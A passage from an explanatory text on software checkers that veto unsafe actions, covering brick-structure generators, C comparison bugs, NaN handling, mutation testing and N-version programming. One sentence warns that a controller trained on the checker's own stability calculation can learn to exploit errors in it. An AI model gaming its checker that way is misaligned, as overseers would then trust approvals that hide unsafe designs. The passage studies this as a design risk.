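Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, use this calculation in BrickGPT, a program that designs toy-brick models from written descriptions. The search favours solutions that need little grip, and each brick then gets a score:

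score = (grip available − largest grip needed) ÷ grip available

The available grip is 0.98 newtons, so a brick that needs 0.49 newtons of grip scores 0.5. A brick scores zero if its forces cannot balance or if it needs more grip than is available, and the whole structure counts as unstable if any brick scores zero. The calculation takes about 0.35 seconds for a typical model of fewer than 200 bricks.

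### BrickGPT and rollback

The controller in BrickGPT is a small language model that the researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained on more than 47,000 stable brick structures with descriptions. It writes a design as a list, one brick per line, giving each brick's size and its position in a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. The checks are ordinary programs that people wrote, not the model, and they run at two points:

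1. After each proposed brick, a program tests whether the brick is one of the eight available types, lies inside the grid and overlaps no earlier brick. If it fails, the model proposes another.
2. After the last brick, the stability calculation runs on the whole design. If any brick scores zero, the program finds the earliest such brick in the list and deletes it and everything after it. It repeats this until the remainder is stable, and the model carries on from there.

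The deletion is called a rollback. The researchers allowed up to 100 rollbacks per design, but the median design needed two and took 40.8 seconds in all. They generated designs for 250 descriptions, with and without the checks.

| Checks in use | Designs with only valid bricks | Stable designs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| Fit and collision, brick by brick | 100% | 24.0% |
| Fit and collision, plus rollback | 100% | 98.8% |

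The model was trained only on stable structures, yet about three-quarters of its designs were unstable without rollback. Testing each brick for fit and collision removed every overlap but did little to improve stability, which depends on the whole structure.

The 98.8% comes from the same calculation that triggered the rollbacks, so it shows only that the designs satisfy that calculation. Whether they would stand depends on how accurately the calculation models real bricks. If the program overestimated the grip between bricks, retrying would favour designs that relied on grip real bricks don't have. People and robots built some of the designs as demonstrations, but these do not give a success rate.

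Pun and colleagues decided against running the stability calculation after every brick because it would have taken longer and would have rejected many designs that are unstable when half-built but stable when complete. BrickGPT therefore checks that the finished model is stable, but not that it can be built in the order listed. The list runs from the bottom layer up, so a brick that hangs from a higher one is listed before the brick that holds it.

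### Finding an order in which nothing falls

Before two robot arms build a BrickGPT design, another program reorders the bricks. It starts from the finished model and looks for bricks the robots could remove one at a time without a collapse, until the baseplate is empty. The robots then build in the reverse order. Each partly built stage must stand by itself and withstand the robots' handling, and the robots must be physically able to carry out each step.

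*Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test for handling. A robot has to press a brick hard to make it grip. The program represents this push as an imaginary heavy brick, of 1 kilogram for example, next to the one the robot is placing, and runs the usual calculation. A kilogram weighs 9.8 newtons, ten times the grip in BrickGPT's calculation, so a brick that sticks out will often fail. The program then searches for a place where the second arm could support the structure, and represents that arm as a brick with negative weight. In the plank example, the push would be a 60-newton weight on the free end, and the supporting arm would be a weight of minus 20 newtons.

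This method tests both the structure and the action in one calculation, but it treats the push as a steady weight. A robot that knocks the structure or presses at an angle exerts a different force, so the imaginary weight needs a safety margin.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the force calculation improves on simpler rules. Their system learns to build a given shape one brick at a time, and a filter removes forbidden placements before it chooses. They tried three filters on 280 shapes and checked by hand whether each plan would work with real bricks. All three filters required each brick to fit the shape, avoid collisions, be in stock and leave room for insertion. With no stability rule, 74 of the 280 plans worked. With the common rule that every brick must have a connected path to the ground, 236 worked, and with the force calculation, all 280 did. The connection rule can fail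 because a long arm of bricks may be connected to the ground but too heavy for the joint that holds it. The filter took about 0.2 seconds a step with the force calculation and under 0.1 without it.

A correct check at every step can still leave the builder stuck. When Liu and colleagues combined the full filter with a conventional search instead of the learned system, every placement it chose was sound, but it completed only four of ten hand-designed shapes because it kept reaching points where the filter allowed no further brick. Getting stuck matters little with toy bricks, but on a building site it could leave an unbraced frame standing overnight. The checker should therefore test the whole sequence before the first lift, then test each step again just before it happens, because the site may no longer match the plan.

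### Training a model to design stable structures

Rollback takes time, so researchers have tried to train models that need less of it. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, published in May, trained a language model called STABLE to turn a three-dimensional shape into bricks in a single pass. They first taught it to imitate existing designs. At that stage it reproduced shapes well, but none of its designs was free of overlapping bricks. They then had it generate its own designs and rewarded it according to four measures:

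- up to 5 points for matching the shape
- up to 3 points for bricks that bridge at least two bricks below them
- up to 2 points for connection to the ground
- a penalty of up to 10 points for overlaps

After this training, 99% of its designs had no overlaps. It averaged 57.64 seconds per structure, compared with 895.41 seconds for BrickGPT with rollback on the same test.

The comparison overstates how much time checking takes. The test asked for copies of given shapes, whereas Pun and colleagues trained BrickGPT's model to work from descriptions and reported a median of 40.8 seconds on their own task. A rollback system also spends most of its time regenerating bricks rather than calculating stability. Running that calculation once on each finished STABLE design would take roughly 0.35 seconds, adding about 1% to the 57.64 seconds. Larger structures take longer to check, and an exact solver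 has needed more than five minutes for some designs of a few hundred bricks.

The four rewards do not include the balance of forces. Xu and colleagues ran the stability calculation on STABLE's designs afterwards and reported a perfect average score, but only 49% of the designs passed their own connectivity check. These results are hard to reconcile, because a disconnected brick has nothing holding it up.

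*ResemBrick* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable outside test, which ran STABLE's designs through an exact force-balance solver. On 42 objects from the collection that STABLE's makers had used, 57% of the designs were fully stable. On 198 scanned objects from a different collection, 14.0% were, and the average design contained about 13 floating bricks. The second test used a slightly larger grid than STABLE's training had, but a side test on 35 objects suggested that grid size was not the cause. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the gap is too large to dismiss on that basis.

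Chen and colleagues' system repairs a design instead of rolling it back. It looks for floating pieces and tries to recut neighbouring bricks so that one of them spans the gap. If that fails, it adds bricks, and as a last resort it deletes the piece. In the terms used earlier, the system modifies a proposal rather than refusing it. All 198 designs for the scanned objects passed the exact solver, as did 41 of the 42. The repair guarantees only that every brick connects to the ground, so Chen and colleagues test stability afterwards, and the one failure among the 42 shows that this test is still necessary.

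Ni, Yan and colleagues (2026) used both rollback and training in *BrickAnything*, so their results help to separate the effects of the two. On 500 difficult shapes, rollback raised the share of stable designs from 72.0% to 82.4%. They then trained the model to prefer whichever of two of its own designs scored better on shape and stability. This raised the share only to 83.4% and cut the average number of rollbacks per design from 0.444 to 0.422. The biggest drop in rollbacks, from about 7 to 0.444, came from having the model give each brick's position relative to the brick it attaches to, instead of as grid coordinates.

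Training therefore makes refusals rarer but does not replace the check. Even after training and rollback, 16.6% of Ni and colleagues' difficult designs were unstable, and only the calculation identified which ones. Rarer refusals still save time and leave a flawed checker fewer unsafe proposals to miss. However, if engineers train the controller on the same stability calculation that the checker uses, as Ni and colleagues did, the controller can learn to exploit any error in it. Xu and colleagues say that designs from their model need expert verification before anyone uses them for load-bearing construction.

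### Building without a fixed plan

All the systems so far start from a description or a target shape. On a real site, the ground is uneven and parts end up slightly out of place, so a fixed plan may become unsafe partway through. In *Learning to Build* (2026), Wang, Kirschner and colleagues gave a robot no plan. Each task specified only points the structure had to reach and areas it had to avoid. The robot stacked square and trapezoidal blocks without glue, in a two-dimensional arrangement.

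At each step, the program lists possible positions for the next block, removes those that would cause a collision, and then removes those that the force calculation shows to be unstable. A learned controller chooses from the rest. After the robot places the block, a camera measures where it landed, and the next round of checks uses the measured position. The controller's choices can therefore change during construction. In two of the completed tasks, the robot built a different structure from the one in the simulation because the blocks had landed slightly out of position.

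The best version of the controller completed all 15 tasks in simulation. The real robot completed 12, and it needed 24 attempts to do so, counting those on tasks it never finished. The failures had different causes:

- In one task, small placement errors built up until the controller could no longer recover, and all six attempts failed.
- In another, the gripper would have hit blocks already in place, and all four attempts failed.
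- Two tasks failed once each because a structure that the calculation had passed collapsed after a slight disturbance. Both succeeded on the second attempt.
- The researchers did not attempt the last task because the structure was only just stable in theory.

The structures that collapsed had wrongly passed the check. The calculation tests only whether some set of balancing forces exists, so it passes a structure that a slight push would topple as well as one with plenty of margin. Where friction matters, real blocks also may not settle into the balanced set of forces that the program found. A checker should therefore require a margin, for example by repeating the calculation with an extra sideways push on each block. The gripper failure is another form of the plank problem, because the program had tested the structure but not the movement needed to build it.

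### What toy bricks leave out

Toy bricks are very strong for their weight. By the figures Chen and colleagues use, one stud's grip could hold up more than 40 eight-stud bricks. A building uses far more of its strength to carry its own weight, and its parts bend. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards ignore friction, deformation and outside forces.

**Joints.** A steel joint gains strength in stages as workers insert a few bolts, then the rest, then tighten the bolts or weld the joint, whereas a toy brick grips fully once pressed down. US safety rules generally require at least two wrench-tight bolts at each connection before the crane releases a beam. The checker must use the joint's current strength, not the finished strength shown in the drawings, so it needs a record of which bolts are in.

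The block calculation cannot detect buckling, in which a slender column bends sideways under a vertical load even though all the forces on it balance. If a brace at mid-height is missing, the column's free length doubles and the load at which it buckles falls to about a quarter. A program that checked only whether forces balance would approve the column with or without the brace.

**Tolerances.** In Wang and colleagues' experiments, blocks landed an average of 1% to 4% of a block's size away from their intended positions. A 2.5% error on the 2-metre plank is 5 centimetres. If that makes the plank stick out 0.85 metres instead of 0.8, its resistance to tipping drops from 40 to 30 newton-metres, and the largest push it can take at the free end drops from 50 to 35 newtons. In a real frame, a column that carries 50 tonnes and leans 20 millimetres out of line has to resist about 10,000 newton-metres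 of bending that an upright column would not. The checker should use measured positions and test the worst position within the measurement error.

Fresh concrete is heavy but has almost no strength. A slab 20 centimetres thick weighs nearly half a tonne per square metre, and moulds and props have to carry all of it until the concrete hardens. This takes days, and longer in cold weather, so removing a prop could be fatal on Tuesday but safe by Friday. The checker therefore needs a measurement of the concrete's current strength, such as a crushing test on a sample from the same batch.

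**Wind.** The brick calculations include only gravity and, at most, the robot's push, but wind can also tip a wall over. A concrete wall panel 3 metres high and 20 centimetres thick, standing on its edge without props, resists tipping with about 1,440 newton-metres for each metre of its length. A wind of 20 metres per second pushes against it with roughly 1,350 newton-metres, so it stays up, but a wind of 21 metres per second pushes with roughly 1,490 and tips it over. The checker therefore has to use the strongest wind expected before the props or the next wall go in.

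Rollback is also far more limited on a building site. BrickGPT can easily delete 50 bricks from a list, but a crane can take back only the piece still on its hook. The crane can therefore transfer a beam's weight to the frame in steps, measure how far the frame moves each time, and lift the beam off again if the frame moves more than calculated.

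## What if the code assigns where it should compare?

A checker can use the right formula for a crane or a half-built frame and still give the wrong answer because a programmer left out one character. In C, which engineers use to write much of the software inside machines, = assigns a value and == compares two values.

### One equals sign or two

A program stores information in variables, named places that each hold a value. Suppose the crane's software has a variable called `people_clear`, which holds 1 when nobody is near the load and 0 when someone is. The instruction `people_clear = 0;` is an assignment, which replaces the variable's value with 0. The expression `people_clear == 0` is a comparison, which leaves the variable unchanged and gives 1 (true) if the variable holds 0, or 0 (false) if it holds anything else.

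A program uses `if` to act on a comparison. The line `if (people_clear == 0) refuse();` runs the instruction `refuse()` when the condition in parentheses is true, and skips it otherwise.

C also accepts `if (people_clear = 0) refuse();` because an assignment in C has a value and an `if` accepts any number as its condition. The value of an assignment is the value it stores, which lets a programmer write `a = b = 0;` to set two variables to 0 at once. An `if` treats 0 as false and every other number as true. The condition `(people_clear = 0)` therefore stores 0 and counts as false, whether or not anyone is near the load. With 1 in place of 0, it would always count as true.

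MITRE's *CWE-481*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes code that assigns a value where it should compare two. In one of its examples, a program meant to accept only the number 100 contains `if (value=100)` and so accepts every number.

### The slip in a crane's code

The lines of crane code in this section are invented. Suppose this one is in the controller:

`if (people_clear = 1) lift();`

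The programmer wanted the crane to lift only when nobody was near. The line instead overwrites the flag with 1, so the condition is always true and the controller proposes the lift every time. If the checker reads the same flag, it also gets 1 and allows the lift even with a worker beside the load. A checker with its own sensor detects the worker and refuses.

The checker would sometimes still read the correct value from the shared variable. Suppose the sensing software updates the variable ten times a second, and the checker reads it a thousandth of a second after the controller's line runs. On about one lift in 100, the sensing software would restore the correct value in between, and the checker would rightly refuse. The fault might therefore be hard to reproduce. Designers can prevent the overwriting by letting only the sensing software write to the variable. The controller's line would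 then cause an error and leave the variable unchanged.

Now suppose the controller is sound and the slip is in the checker:

`if (overload = 1) refuse();`

This line refuses every lift, so the crew notices on the first morning and a programmer soon finds the missing character. The mistake can go unnoticed for longer in a line that seldom runs, such as one that applies only when two cranes share a load. MITRE notes that the slip usually causes obvious problems and is likely to survive only where the code gets little testing and the line rarely runs.

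Another line in the checker has the opposite effect:

`if (people_clear = 0) refuse();`

A checker with this bug never refuses a lift. On an ordinary day the crane works as it would with a correct checker, because a correct checker would also allow almost every lift. The error matters only when the controller proposes a lift with someone too close. If that happens once in 100,000 lifts and the crane makes 100 lifts a day, the first such lift comes after 1,000 working days on average, or about four years. Even then the beam may miss the worker, leaving no accident to investigate.

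A second program therefore catches any error in the controller that leads to an unsafe proposal, provided the error has not also corrupted the data the second program reads. Nothing similar catches errors in the second program itself. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of machine software, called the controller the "doer" and the second program the "checker". The doer can have a low safety integrity level, a grade that sets how strong the evidence for a safety function has to be, but the checker must meet a higher one because it is entirely responsible for safety.

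Writing the checker to refuse by default is good practice, but it doesn't help with this mistake. If the checker allows a lift only through the line `if (people_clear = 1) allow();`, it allows every lift.

### Warnings that a pair of parentheses turns off

GCC, a widely used compiler, translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. It can warn about an assignment inside a condition but cannot simply reject it, because such assignments have proper uses. For example, a programmer may want to use one line to fetch the next sensor reading and test whether there was one.

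Programmers who intend the assignment add a second pair of parentheses, and GCC then gives no warning. A test that Myers wrote for the compiler requires a warning for `if (a = b)` and none for `if ((a = b))`.

The convention can mislead the people who most need the warning. elanthis (2006), in *misleading warning for assignment used as truth construct*, reported that a novice had typed `if (var = 0)` and received the message "suggest parentheses around assignment used as truth value". The novice added the parentheses, which removed the warning but not the error. A GCC developer replied that the message was clear. Pinski (2021), in *unhelpful -Wparentheses suggestion for assignment from non-zero constant*, agreed that GCC should mention both possibilities, an intended assignment and a mistyped comparison, as the Clang compiler does.

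### The Linux case

In November 2003 someone apparently tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux operating system using a single equals sign. The Linux developers kept the master copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper and a second copy in CVS, for people who did not want to use BitKeeper. An intruder seems to have broken into the CVS server and added two lines to the code there.

The lines looked like a routine check that returned an error if a program called a certain function with an odd combination of options and had user number 0, which belongs to the administrator, who may do anything on the machine. But the condition ended in `(current->uid = 0)`, which set the calling program's user number to 0 instead of testing it, and so gave the program full control. The condition then counted as false, so the check never returned an error. For the same reason, the crane's `if (people_clear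 = 0) refuse();` never calls `refuse()`.

An automated check caught the change, which nobody had spotted by reading the code. McVoy (2003), whose company made BitKeeper, explained in *BK2CVS problem* that its software compared the two copies every night using checksums, short numbers calculated from a file's contents. The copies no longer matched, and the change lacked the usual pointer to a record of its approval. McVoy's team restored the file in less than 24 hours. When another developer on the mailing list pointed out that the lines looked like a backdoor, McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that".

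A compiler warning would not have helped. Someone else on the list noted that the assignment stood in parentheses, which stop GCC from warning. The parentheses don't prove intent, because C requires them there, as a commenter on the blog Freedom to Tinker explained. The assignment was the second half of an "and" condition, and without parentheses the compiler would have grouped the symbols differently and rejected the line. GCC's warning therefore cannot catch an assignment in that position, whether deliberate or accidental. The stronger evidence of an attack is that the change bypassed the approval process. Nobody has identified who made it.

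Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, wrote that the lines could not have reached an official release because he took changes only by email or through BitKeeper. Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, thought a company that built its own version from the second copy might have included them. A crane's operators could likewise compare the checker on the machine each night with the version that engineers approved. This would reveal tampering or a corrupted file, but not an error in the approved version.

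### Rules and languages that block the slip

Coding rules can be stricter than compilers. One of the C rules published by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University bars an assignment as either half of an "and" condition, so it covers the Linux line. The rule still permits `if ((x = y))`, so a project could follow it and still contain the novice's error. Because a checker is small, a team could reasonably ban assignments in its conditions altogether.

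Static analysers, programs that examine code without running it, can enforce such rules. According to SEI, several check this one fully, while Clang's warning catches only some violations. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against this mistake.

Programmers can also put the constant on the left and write `if (0 == people_clear)`. If they leave out an equals sign, the line assigns a value to the number 0, and every compiler rejects it. MITRE and SEI both recommend this order, but it doesn't help when both sides are variables. Suppose the checker should confirm that the load chart selected by the crew matches the counterweights on the crane, and the code says `if (fitted_chart = selected_chart) allow();`. The line replaces the record of what is on the crane with whatever the crew selected, and then allows the lift.

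A checker doesn't need to change its inputs, so its programmers can mark them all as constant with the C keyword `const`. The compiler then rejects any line that assigns to one, in either kind of condition. I doubt there is an easier protection.

Some languages prevent this mistake. Python, Rust and Go reject `if x = 0`, and Ada uses a different symbol, `:=`, for assignment. Java rejects the mistake for numbers but, as MITRE explains, accepts it for true-or-false variables, the type most programmers would choose for `people_clear`. MITRE advises leaving out the comparison and writing `if (people_clear)`, which has no equals sign to get wrong.

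The reverse mistake, comparing where the programmer meant to assign, has its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-482*. Suppose a worker walks under the load and the sensing software should record this with `people_clear = 0;`. If the programmer types `people_clear == 0;`, the program compares the values, discards the result and leaves the variable at 1. A flag that always reports a clear site causes no obvious problem, although MITRE expects the mistake to cause one, as it does in MITRE's example of a list that never stores the items a program adds to it. Every program that relies on the flag then reads the same wrong value.

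MITRE gives the prevalence of these slips as "undetermined" for each language it lists, and its entries have no figures for code written by AI tools. An engineer therefore has no known error rate to start from, for people or AI. The compiler settings, the `const` markings and the static analyser work the same way whether a person or an AI tool wrote the line, so there is little reason to leave any of them out.

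### Other slips that switch a check off

The defences above do not apply to the many errors that contain no misplaced equals sign. The examples below use the earlier crane, which is allowed to lift up to 5.9 tonnes at a radius of 25 metres.

A boundary error puts the point where an answer changes in the wrong place. A checker could correctly enforce the rule of at least two bolts per connection with the line `if (bolts > 1) allow();`. If a programmer types `bolts >= 1` (one or more) instead, the checker lets the crane release a beam held by a single bolt. The two versions give different answers only when there is exactly one bolt.

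With a swapped sign, the program subtracts where it should add. In the earlier example, a fast turn carried the 5.4-tonne beam 2.2 metres outward, from 25 metres to 27.2, beyond the crane's limit. If the checker subtracts the shift, it calculates 22.8 metres and allows the movement. A test on a stationary crane would miss this error, because the shift is zero and either sign gives the right answer.

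Mixed units can cause errors that are easy to notice or hard to notice. If the load is in pounds and the limit in kilograms, 5.4 tonnes becomes 11,905 against a limit of 5,900, and the checker refuses lifts that are well within the chart. If the load is in kilograms and the limit in pounds, the limit becomes 13,007 and the checker allows up to 13 tonnes, nearly double the 6.9 tonnes that would tip the crane. Confusing metric tonnes with US short tons changes the limit by only about 10%, which is harder to spot but still uses up most of the crane's reserve.

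Overflow happens when a number is too big for the space a program has given it. A common type of whole number in C holds values up to 32,767. Suppose the checker stores the load in kilograms as this type, and the crane is lifting close to its base, where its limit is 30 tonnes. A load of 31 tonnes fits, and the checker rejects it. A load of 33 tonnes does not fit, and on most computers it wraps round to −32,536 kg, which is below the limit, so the checker allows it.

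An overflow can make a program skip a safety check. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, examined six massive overdoses from a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987. In the last of them, at Yakima in Washington State, the software should have checked that a part of the machine was in position before turning on the beam. It ran this check only when a certain variable was not 0. The set-up routine added 1 to the variable on every pass, when it could have stored a 1 instead. The variable occupied one byte, which holds at most 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to 0 and the program skipped the check.

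The routine ran several hundred times while staff prepared a patient. On 17 January 1987 the operator pressed the "set" button during a run when the variable was 0, and the machine delivered its full beam while the parts meant to spread the beam were out of position. The patient died in April from complications of the overdose, according to the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. The manufacturer repaired the code by storing a fixed value instead of adding to the variable.

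Ordinary testing would probably have missed this. If testers had set up the same dangerous position ten times and pressed the button at random moments, there would have been a 96% chance that the check worked every time. They would have needed about 765 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Someone who had read the code could have set the variable to 255 and seen the failure on the next pass.

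Rounding errors can also build up. Computers cannot store one tenth exactly in binary, and Koopman's lecture slides *Floating Point* (2020) describe a Patriot missile battery in 1991 that counted time in tenths of a second. After 100 hours its clock was wrong by about a third of a second, so its radar looked in the wrong place for an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans. A crane's checker that issues permissions that expire after a few seconds should count time in whole units, such as milliseconds.

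### A reading that is not a number

Computers have a special value, NaN or "not a number", for the result of a calculation with no answer, such as 0 ÷ 0. Suppose the checker averages the valid load readings from the past second. If the cable to the load sensor comes loose, there are no valid readings, and the program divides a total of 0 by a count of 0, which makes the load NaN.

Testing whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to any value gives false. If `load` is NaN, the line `if (load > limit) refuse();` therefore does nothing, and the checker allows the lift even though the load is unknown. Any ordinary sum that includes NaN also gives NaN. A crane's checker has to add up the effects of swing, wind and tilt, so a single invalid wind reading could disable the overload test as well.

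Koopman's slides show a test of this on a robot vehicle with a speed limiter. The vehicle stayed within the limit when commanded to drive at 3 metres per second and at infinite speed, but exceeded it when the command was NaN ("not a number").

The same error was still in current robot software this year. ROS 2, a collection of software that many robots run on, lets programmers declare a permitted range for a setting. bartalor (2026), in *node_parameters*, found that the range test accepted NaN. The test rejected a value if it was below the minimum or above the maximum, and both comparisons are false for NaN. It also accepted infinite values, because of a faulty shortcut for numbers almost equal to a limit. bartalor, who disclosed using the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, changed the test to reject a value unless it is at least the minimum and at most the maximum. Those comparisons are also false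 for NaN, so the test now rejects it. The project adopted the change on 28 May 2026, with a test for each of the three bad values.

A checker that modifies proposals has the same weakness. Dirk (2014) described a control system that replaced any value above its upper limit with the limit. NaN is never larger than the limit, so the system passed it on unchanged.

Turning the test round is good practice, but it relies on the machine treating NaN in the standard way. Opto 22's *Some conditions always evaluate to true* (2019) reported that in one version of an industrial controller's built-in software, "equal", "greater than or equal" and "less than or equal" all wrongly came out true for NaN. A checker that allowed a lift only if the load was less than or equal to the limit would therefore have allowed an unknown load. The usually dangerous `load > limit` is not among the faulty comparisons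 listed. Some compiler settings that speed up arithmetic also let the compiler delete a test for NaN, on the assumption that NaN never occurs.

Testing every reading for validity before using it in any comparison is safer. Opto 22 recommended this until it fixed the fault, and SEI recommends it for C, along with a test for infinite values. MISRA C, a set of rules for critical software, forbids calculations that produce invalid or infinite values undetected, according to IAR's *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.15*. The checker should then confirm on the real hardware that an invalid reading leads to a refusal.

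Invalid values can appear in the proposal as well as in the readings. In a 2020 race for driverless cars, one car turned straight into a wall. According to The Drive's *Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, an engineer on its team explained that the steering signal had become NaN on an earlier lap and the steering had locked fully to the right. The command to accelerate still worked. A checker should refuse the whole proposal if any value in it is invalid, even if the other values look normal.

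### Testing the checker with unsafe proposals

According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), robot software is harder to test than ordinary software, mainly because it works so closely with hardware. The part of a checker that makes the decision is easier to test because it receives numbers and returns an answer. Engineers can send it thousands of invented proposals without using a crane.

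Many of those proposals should be unsafe, because safe ones cannot reveal a false pass. Six tests might be:

- 5.0 tonnes at 25 metres, crane at rest, nobody near (the checker should allow it)
- the same lift with a worker near the load (refuse)
- 5.9 tonnes at 25 metres, at rest, nobody near (allow, because it is exactly the limit)
- 5.4 tonnes at 25 metres, turning at 2.2 turns a minute (refuse)
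- 33 tonnes close in, where the limit is 30 tonnes (refuse)
- a load reading of NaN (refuse)

Engineers can use mutation testing to find out whether the tests are good enough. They make copies of the checker, plant one deliberate error in each and run the tests again. If a copy passes every test, a real error of that kind could pass too. The table lists six errors planted in an otherwise correct checker.

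| Planted error | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| `people_clear = 0` where the code had `people_clear == 0` | Worker near the load |
| The checker refuses a load equal to the limit | 5.9 tonnes at rest |
| The checker subtracts the outward shift | 5.4 tonnes while turning |
| Limit in pounds, load in kilograms | 5.4 tonnes while turning |
| Load stored as a number no larger than 32,767 | 33 tonnes |
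| "Refuse if the load is over the limit" where the code had "refuse unless it is within the limit" | NaN |

An ordinary safe lift exposes none of them. A crane that has worked for a year without incident has mostly repeated that one test, perhaps 25,000 times.

Some planted errors don't change the code's behavior. Replacing `bolts > 1` with `bolts >= 2` gives the same answer for every whole number, so no test can detect the change and someone has to set it aside by hand. Planted errors also cannot reveal a missing rule, because if the checker has no line about workers on a platform, there is no line to alter.

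Engineers choose tests for the dangers they think of, so random testing is a useful addition. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a method that tests a robot with random combinations of ordinary and exceptional values from a list and checks whether it breaks a safety rule. The method found failures caused by infinite values, NaN and limited precision, among other things, and commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed. Tests for a crane should also vary the timing of commands, because a command to release the hook is correct after the crew has put the bolts in but dangerous a minute earlier.

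Testing can continue after the crane enters service. Each morning, with the brake on and the hook empty, the crew could send the checker a set of proposals, one breaking each rule, and confirm that it refuses them all. A checker containing `if (people_clear = 0) refuse();` would fail on the first morning, while without the test the bug might have gone unnoticed for four years. The test proposals should pass through the same inputs and the same code as real ones, because a separate test mode could work while the real path is broken.

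## Do separately written programs fail separately?

Warnings, coding rules and tests catch mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. A second program, written separately by someone else, may protect against some of the others. One author may swap a sign and the other may mix up pounds and kilograms, so the two programs may get different lifts wrong. In experiments with students in the 1980s and AI coding agents in 2026, extra programs helped, but the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain.

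### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification. The machine runs all the versions and acts on the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million runs, once for each pair that can fail together.

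Supporters expected other savings too. They thought two versions were unlikely to contain the same fault, so testers could compare their outputs on huge numbers of inputs without working out the right answers. They also thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Some designers ran two separately written programs and put the system in a safe state if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs gave different results. This works much like a checker's veto, but it fails when both programs are wrong at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the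 Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that the arguments for using multiple versions all depend on the versions failing independently, and designed an experiment to test that assumption.

### Twenty-seven launch programs

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It tested 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers to make the decision. It produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result was wrong or the program crashed.

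The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so they had already removed many ambiguities from the specification.

Every student received 15 worked examples for finding bugs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set, because a shared set would have filtered out the faults that programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases. The inputs represented unusual radar events, and they estimated that a million of these would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

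Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But many inputs caused several programs to fail.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The same calculation predicts that three or more would fail together on fewer than one input, but they did so on 704. The total of 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

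The counts also cover pairs of programs, which are closer to the case of a controller and a checker. An average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on 0.4. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures more than fiftyfold, but an engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would have expected a reduction of nearly 2,000 times.

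About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Typing mistakes tended to appear in only one. For example, one programmer typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and the program failed on 1,297 inputs. The shared faults were mostly subtler errors of understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact mathematics, but the cosine of 0 degrees is 1 and the cosine of 1 degree is 0.99985, so after rounding the angles look the same. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

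Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Similar teaching did not explain the mistakes either, since every shared fault they had examined appeared at both universities. The student with the most professional experience of this kind of programming wrote a program with several shared faults.

Avizienis and some former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the other experiments had not tested for independence. A NASA-led study tested for it with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the critics' own, and also rejected independence. More testing may not help much, because the people who write the tests are likely to overlook what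 the programmers overlooked.

Both sides were partly right about the usefulness of voting. Averaged over groups of three programs, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a worthwhile improvement, but independent failures would have reduced it to about 0.000001. The size of the gap comes from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so it can't be assumed to hold for a crane.

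### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Suppose two students sit the same exam in separate rooms. If one gets question 9 wrong, the other is more likely than usual to get it wrong too, because question 9 is probably hard. Eckhardt and Lee built a theory of program failures on this idea in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989.

The theory gives every input a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it, as Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen explain in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* (2004). The random choice is from all the programs that comparable authors might have written. A program's average difficulty over all inputs is its expected probability of failure on demand (pfd). On any one input, two separate authors really do fail independently, so the chance that both fail there is one difficulty times the other. Averaging this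 over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = pfd_A × pfd_B + covariance

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. It is the average of the product of the two difficulties, minus the product of their averages.

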